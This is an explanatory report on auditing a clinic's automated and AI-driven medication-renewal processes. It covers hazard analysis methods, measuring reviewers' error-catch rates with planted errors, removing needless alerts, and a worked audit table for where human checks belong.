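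The 2019 ICO guidance called for regular monitoring reports that flag when reviewers routinely agree with the system. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies preparing for Article 26 often offer an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight and assume it is enough. A chart can show who has the authority to override the system, but not whether that person has the time or skill to do so.

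If a regulator looks only at agreement rates, reviewers can escape scrutiny by rejecting a few orders at random. Tests with planted errors would be harder to game, but none of these rules sets a minimum catch rate. Shojaei and colleagues are still asking regulators to define the minimum oversight actions and escalation thresholds for clinical AI. Until someone sets these standards, a hospital whose reviewers catch six errors in ten can't know whether its system is "effectively" overseen.

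## Auditing existing automation for where a person is needed

No regulator has set a minimum catch rate, but a hospital can measure its own reviewers' rate. It first has to find out which of its automated actions have a reviewer and which need one.

Published research suggests that hospitals often lack this information. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The title goes further than this finding, because a hospital can monitor a system without reporting it. A larger review, *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (2026), shows a similar gap in reporting, as only four of its 50 studies gave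 an override rate.

*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) reports that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI tools they use, and that such work rarely gets funding. The lack of funding is likely one reason the work isn't done. The national roadmap from the Australian Alliance for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, AAAiH (2026), calls for immediate resources to monitor AI in routine use. Another reason may be that no one has clear responsibility for monitoring a system and correcting it, even where the law may well apply. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this an "accountability vacuum".

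### Listing what acts by itself

The audit starts with a list of everything that acts on a patient's order or record without a person starting it each time. In the renewal clinic, the list obviously includes the AI system, but it may also include a rule, written years ago, that closes any request left unanswered for 14 days. Old rules belong on the list because people forget about them. Knight Capital's losses, for example, came from a function it had stopped using nine years earlier.

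The list should also include vendor features, such as one that files incoming laboratory results under the patient with the closest matching name. Products with regulatory clearance should be listed too. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026) warns buyers that authorisation is not enough evidence that a product is safe in their setting or fits their workflow.

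Purchasing records show which products the clinic bought, but not the rules that staff added later. To find those rules, the auditor can search the logs for orders, letters and record changes with no user's name attached.

### Splitting products into actions, and finding who can step in

The auditor then breaks each entry into task-action pairs. For a lisinopril request, the renewal system might send the order unchanged, shorten it, refuse it or ask the patient for a blood test. The auditor lists these on separate lines because each action carries different risks.

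For each pair, the auditor records who can intervene now, at what point and by what means. The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* sets out four questions about any handover: when it should happen, who should take over, what they need to receive and how they should receive it. Its example is an insulin pump in intensive care that predicts it will lose control of a patient's blood sugar. The pump sounds an alarm that signals the nurse to take over, and she can see the reason for the alert, what insulin the pump has given and what is predicted to happen next.

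The second question needs a more specific answer than "the clinicians". Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight doesn't arise by accident, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them. Their template also covers people further from the case. For software that looks for bleeding on brain scans, it includes a senior radiologist who audits decisions and a safety officer who watches for a decline in performance.

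The auditor should watch each intervention being carried out rather than copy its description from the policy. If the policy says that the night clinician can cancel an order, the auditor can time her as she cancels a mock order.

### Rating the danger

Four ratings help decide whether an action needs a person: how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it, how likely someone is to notice it in time, and how long the action can wait for a check. If a mistake would be harmful, irreversible and hard to detect, a person needs to check the action beforehand if there is time. If there isn't, the clinic needs tighter limits on what the system may do.

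Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an established way to produce such ratings. A team maps a process, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it would be to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the highest-numbered failures first.

Suppose the clinic scores each item from 1 to 4. Filing another patient's potassium result in a record might score 4 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 4 for difficulty of detection, for a product of 16. A small error in the quantity of moisturising cream that happens every day and goes unnoticed would score 1, 4 and 4, which also gives 16, although the first failure could kill a patient. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) therefore warn in *The medical algorithmic audit* against treating the number as a measure of safety or setting a cut-off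 for acceptable risk. They use it only to rank problems and to compare one audit with the next. The clinic should also examine every failure with the top severity score, whatever its total.

The rankings are not very stable either. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) collected 62 hazard analyses, three-quarters of which used FMEA. In one, five failures were high-risk by the raters' average score, but 16 were if one rater's high score was enough. In another study, which covered three sites, 22 of 135 failures were rated high-risk at one site and 110 of 146 at another. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the sites. Even so, a clinic should keep the individual scores and discuss large disagreements, because a nurse who scores a failure much higher than everyone else may have seen it happen.

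### Dangers that arise when nothing breaks

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is good at finding broken steps. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back. It then asks when each control action would be dangerous if given, withheld or mistimed, and works out how that could happen.

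The action "release the lisinopril order" is dangerous if a hospital has stopped the drug. Withholding the order is dangerous if the patient has run out, and releasing it an hour before a blood result arrives may be too. The last stage might show that the clinician released the order because her screen showed "no letters", when there were only no letters that the software could read. The software and the clinician both did what the designers expected, so a team looking for failed steps could easily miss the problem.

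In one radiosurgery study that Hindmarsh and colleagues include, a team applied FMEA and STPA to the same system. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, and STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions with 472 scenarios that could cause them. These counts measure different things, so the longer list doesn't prove that STPA is better. Because STPA can generate so much material, a small clinic might use it only for its few most dangerous actions.

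Newer applications show who needs to take part. For *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (2026), four physicists experienced in hazard analysis worked with the hospital staff who used the radiotherapy machine. For *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (2025), the team began before the clinic had treated anyone on its new system and continued through the first year, so it could compare its predictions with experience. An audit of automation already in use can draw on such experience from the start.

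Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied STPA to doctors working with diagnostic AI. The hazards they identified include automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which a doctor rejects sound advice because it comes from a machine. One of their constraints is that the clinician "must not rely too heavily" on the system. A hospital can't enforce that constraint without a measure of reliance, such as a catch rate. They left out data quality and algorithm failures, so a hospital would have to examine those separately.

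### Looking for patterns in the errors

The medical algorithmic audit that Liu and colleagues propose fills that gap. In its five stages, auditors define what the system is for and what it should achieve, map the system and the clinical work around it, collect the data and documents, test the system, and decide what to do about the results. Hospital staff can do much of this without seeing the system's code, if the developer lets them run the system on their own cases.

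The testing stage examines the system's actual errors, which a workshop with FMEA or STPA cannot do. In an audit of software that detects hip fractures, the overall error rate was 2.5%. The auditor noticed that patients with abnormal bones or joints kept appearing among the errors, labelled all such cases in the data and found an error rate of 50% among them. If these patients made up 1% of the total, they would account for a fifth of all errors. A hospital could send their scans straight to a radiologist, as long as someone can identify the patients beforehand.

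A good average can hide poor performance on the patients who matter most. A system that looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on patients who had a chest drain, which treats the condition, but 0.77 on those without one, whose collapsed lung might not have been found yet. The system had partly learned to recognise the drain.

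An auditor who examines 40 small subgroups will probably find one with a high error rate by chance, so Liu and colleagues treat such a finding as a lead to confirm in a larger sample.

| Method | How the auditor works | Fault it could bring to light in the renewal clinic | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Asks how each step could fail | The laboratory's result goes into the wrong patient's record | Harm when every step works as designed |
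| STPA | Asks when each control action would be unsafe | Two clinicians each assume that the other is handling a held order | How often the system is wrong, and for which patients |
| Algorithmic audit | Looks for patterns in the system's errors | Errors are far more common in records imported from another hospital | Faults absent from the test data, and misuse of correct outputs |

### Choosing what to change

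For each task-action pair, the clinic can then add, move, strengthen or remove a human step, or change nothing. Moving a step usually means putting it earlier, and strengthening it might mean giving the reviewer more time or better evidence. If no practical check would make an action safe, the clinic should stop the system from taking that action. Liu and colleagues give hospitals similar options, from extra oversight to limited use or complete withdrawal. They also recommend weighing the harm of sudden withdrawal against the harm of continued use.

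Deciding to withdraw a system is easier if the hospital has agreed in advance on a minimum performance level below which it will stop using the system at once. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* says researchers still need to work out which measurements should trigger action, so for now each hospital has to choose and justify its own.

Audits that look only for dangers tend to create more work. Hindmarsh and colleagues found that the remedies in their 62 studies usually added to the department's workload. Each extra check may look harmless on its own, but the same few people have to do all of them. The auditor should therefore also ask whether each existing step works, and whether anyone would be worse off without it.

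### Testing a step that already exists

Checking the logs is the easiest way to test whether a clinician is reading the orders she reviews. A single review time or override rate doesn't prove much, but comparing cases is more informative. She should take longer over a patient on nine medicines than over a patient on one, and if her times are the same, she probably isn't reading. The software can also log which documents she opens. If 40 orders in a month came with a new hospital letter and she opened only 12 of the letters, the log is enough to show a problem.

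Recording a reviewer's judgement before and after she sees the system's answer helps show why errors get through. Suppose 20 of the system's orders are wrong. Her judgement from the record alone contradicts 17 of them, but after seeing the system's orders she objects to only 14 of those. She missed the problem in three cases, which suggests that she needs better evidence on the screen. In another three, she saw the problem but deferred to the system. A better screen is less likely to help with those, and the clinic should find out whether she trusts the system too much or fears the consequences of contradicting it.

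A third test is independent re-review, in which a second clinician works through the same cases without seeing the first one's decisions. Suppose the first finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first clinician found 18 of the second's 24, so her catch rate is about 75%. If the 30 errors she found are about 75% of the total, the total is about 40. Together they found 36, so about four errors remain.

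This method uses real errors, but it assumes that the two clinicians miss different things. If neither can see a scanned letter, both will miss every error that depends on it, and the estimate of four will be too low.

### Planting errors

The clinic can also plant, or seed, errors and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 14 of 20, the catch rate is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so reviewers could be missing anywhere from one error in eight to more than half. Catching 70 of 100 would narrow the interval to about 60% to 79%. Even if reviewers caught all 20 errors in the smaller test, the lower limit would be 83%.

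The result also depends on which errors the clinic plants. Suppose ten of the 20 are doses that conflict with another entry on the same screen, and the other ten are warnings inside hospital letters. The reviewers might catch all ten dose conflicts but only four of the warnings. If the clinic looked only at the 70% average, it would overlook that reviewers missed most of the warnings in letters. It should therefore plant the kinds of error that the hazard analysis ranked as most serious and report each kind separately.

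The clinic can use the catch rate to estimate how many errors reviewers miss. If reviewers corrected 35 wrong orders last month and catch 70% of errors, there were about 50 wrong orders and about 15 got through. At the catch rate's limits of 46% and 88%, the number that got through could be from about 5 to 42. The estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The clinic also needs a second clinician to check a sample of the orders that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

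### Seeding in live care

Measuring the accuracy of human reviewers is already routine in a few areas of medicine. Liu and colleagues mention the UK's screening programmes for breast cancer and diabetic eye disease, and say that most other clinical tasks have nothing similar. A clinic that also plants false orders among those of real patients has to make sure that the test can't hurt anyone.

The safest way to test whether staff catch errors is a practice session with invented patients. But staff know they are being tested and will probably take more care than usual, so the clinic should treat the result as a best case. Planting errors in the live queue gives a more realistic figure but needs several precautions.

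- The clinic should invent a patient and never alter a real one's record, because another clinician might act on the false result.
- Each planted order should carry a hidden tag that makes the sending software refuse it. Staff should test that block before they plant anything.
- The screen should reveal the test as soon as the clinician decides. Otherwise she might spend ten minutes trying to phone a patient who doesn't exist.
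- Nobody should plant errors when the queue is long, or in work such as sepsis care where minutes matter.

Planted cases also take time from real patients. If the system escalates 24 cases an hour and the clinic adds one planted case for every 100, the clinician will see about two a day, or four minutes of extra work. The clinic would need about ten working days to plant 20 errors and ten weeks to plant 100. If 1% of the real orders she reviews are wrong, planting at this rate doubles the number of errors she sees. That may make her more alert, which is good for patients, but the measured catch rate would then overstate how well she catches errors after the clinic stops planting them.

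Some staff will object that the clinic is deceiving them. The clinic can reduce the deception by agreeing the rules with clinicians first and announcing that it plants errors, without saying when. It should not use the results to discipline individuals. Twenty cases are too few to judge one person fairly, and a clinician who fears for her job has a reason to look for signs of a fake instead of danger. More seriously, she may mistake a real emergency for a test, so staff must treat every case as real until the screen identifies it as a test. The clinic should also ask an ethics committee whether the exercise needs its approval.

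The objections to testing reviewers have to be weighed against the risks of not testing them. Without tests, patients are still exposed to the errors reviewers miss, and the hospital doesn't know how many there are.

### Removing interruptions that help nobody

The best-documented audit that removed human steps is Clickbusters, a programme that began at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in 2020 and that VUMC (2022) calls a grassroots effort. A patient had died at the medical center in 2017 after a dispensing-cabinet override. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, by McCoy, Russo and colleagues, describes how the programme worked.

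The hospital's record system had 419 alerts, which appeared 488,425 times a week. Staff accepted 1.5% of all alerts and 9.1% of those that interrupted them. The programme's leaders sorted the alerts into 141 groups and gave each group a burden score: the number of times its alerts appeared plus ten times the number of interruptive alerts that staff overrode. The flu vaccination group scored 106,550, from 39,740 appearances and 6,681 overrides.

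Twenty-four volunteers, many of them clinicians with some training in building software tools, then chose alerts to review. They looked up why the hospital had created each alert, read a sample of cases where staff hadn't accepted it, checked the medical evidence and discussed changes with the people affected. The most productive volunteers won a "golden mouse" trophy.

The volunteers reviewed 84 alerts, left 32 alone, changed 42 and switched off 10. One change replaced a pop-up about children's high blood pressure with a marker beside the reading. The programme cut the number of alerts by about 71,000 a week, or 15%, after allowing for other changes over the same period. More than half of that reduction came from switching off one alert about managing chronic illness. The volunteer who handled it was a primary care doctor without the software training, which is a good reason to include ordinary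 users in an audit.

McCoy and colleagues describe the 71,000 as clicks saved, but fewer than one in ten of the original alerts had interrupted anyone, so the time saved may be smaller than it sounds. They also didn't measure whether patients were safer or whether anyone missed a warning that an old alert would have given. The work took 120 hours of preparation, plus anywhere from two to more than 20 hours from each volunteer.

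*Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* (2021) describes a children's hospital that reportedly cut interruptive drug-interaction alerts by 40% by suppressing some and using patients' data to filter others. Software can help find alerts to remove or improve. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (2024) analysed how Vanderbilt's staff had responded to past alerts and produced suggestions that could remove 9.3% of them, although manual reviewers had already found some of the same improvements. *Why do users override alerts?* (2024) used a language model to summarise the comments people leave when they override alerts, which can quickly show an auditor that an alert appears at the wrong moment.

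Before removing an alert for good, a clinic can hide it for a month while the software keeps recording when it would have appeared. A clinician then checks those cases for harm that the alert might have prevented. If the alert concerns a rare but deadly error, a month without harm proves little, and the clinic should narrow the alert instead of removing it.

### Checks that nobody assigned

An auditor who reads only policies and logs will miss the checks that people have added on their own. In a Danish hospital, Vase and colleagues observed clinicians using a long-established speech recognition system to write their notes. The system was reliable only because clinicians kept checking and correcting its output, yet the hospital had never clearly made this part of anyone's job. Vase and colleagues call the effort of keeping this arrangement going "overhead work", much of it invisible. They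 also point out that the corrected notes are used both to care for the patient and to improve the AI.

Small checks add up to many hours of work. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took about 71 hours of clinicians' time. Each alert took about five seconds, too little for anyone to complain about a single one.

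In the renewal clinic, a receptionist might habitually compare the name on every outgoing order with the name on the request. At 15 seconds each, checking 960 orders a day would take her four hours. In an audit, the system would also seem never to confuse two patients, because she would correct those mistakes before anyone recorded them. If she left, the mistakes would start reaching the pharmacy, and the clinic would probably blame the latest software update.

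The auditor should ask staff which checks they do that no policy requires, and why they started. The clinic should then decide whether to make each check an official task with time set aside, have software do it, or stop it if it catches nothing. It should also send the corrections staff make to the developer, so that staff don't have to correct the same fault for years.

### A worked audit for the renewal clinic

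The table applies the procedure to part of the renewal clinic's automation. At present the clinician reviews 24 cases an hour. The ratings and volumes are invented.

| Task and action | Who can intervene now | Harm, and whether anyone can undo it | Chance of noticing in time | Time for a check | Change | Reviews an hour, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an unchanged lisinopril renewal | The clinician, until the patient collects it | Serious, partly reversible | Low | Hours to days | Add approval if the software can't read a hospital letter | 0, then 3 |
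| Send a warfarin renewal | The clinician, but the order goes out after ten minutes if she doesn't respond | Severe, often irreversible | Low | Days, if tablets remain | Strengthen: keep the order on hold until someone decides | 4, then 4 |
| Send an opioid renewal | The clinician, who approves each one | Severe, often irreversible | Moderate | Hours to days | Keep approval and test it with planted errors | 11, then 11 |
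| Refuse a renewal because a blood test is overdue | Nobody, unless the patient complains | Serious, reversible if caught early | Moderate | Days, if tablets remain | Add a clinician's decision | 0, then 4 |
| Close a request after 14 days (old rule) | Nobody | Serious, reversible if caught early | Low, because nobody gets a message | A day | Add a clinician's decision before closing | 0, then 1 |
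| File a laboratory result by name (vendor feature) | The clinician, if she notices while approving an order | Severe, often irreversible | Very low | Minutes | Move the check: reception confirms any mismatch before filing | No separate review |
| Renew a moisturising cream | The clinician, who approves each one | Minor, reversible | High | Weeks | Remove approval and read a monthly sample | 9, then 0 |

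The clinician spends 18 minutes of every hour approving moisturising cream, but nobody reviews the refusals or the closed requests. Both can leave a patient without tablets, although most people wouldn't think of them as AI decisions.

If the clinic made only the additions, she would have 32 reviews an hour. She can complete 30, so the queue would grow all day and the added checks would make patients less safe. Removing the cream approvals as well would bring the total down to 23.

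That figure still makes the plan look better than it is, because the eight new reviews are harder than the nine old ones. If each takes three minutes instead of two, her reviewing time rises from 48 to 54 minutes an hour, and patients wait more than twice as long for a decision. The clinic should time the new reviews for a week before it adopts the change. If they take three minutes, it could bring in a second clinician for the busiest hours, or have an assistant find and read out the unreadable letters before the cases reach her.
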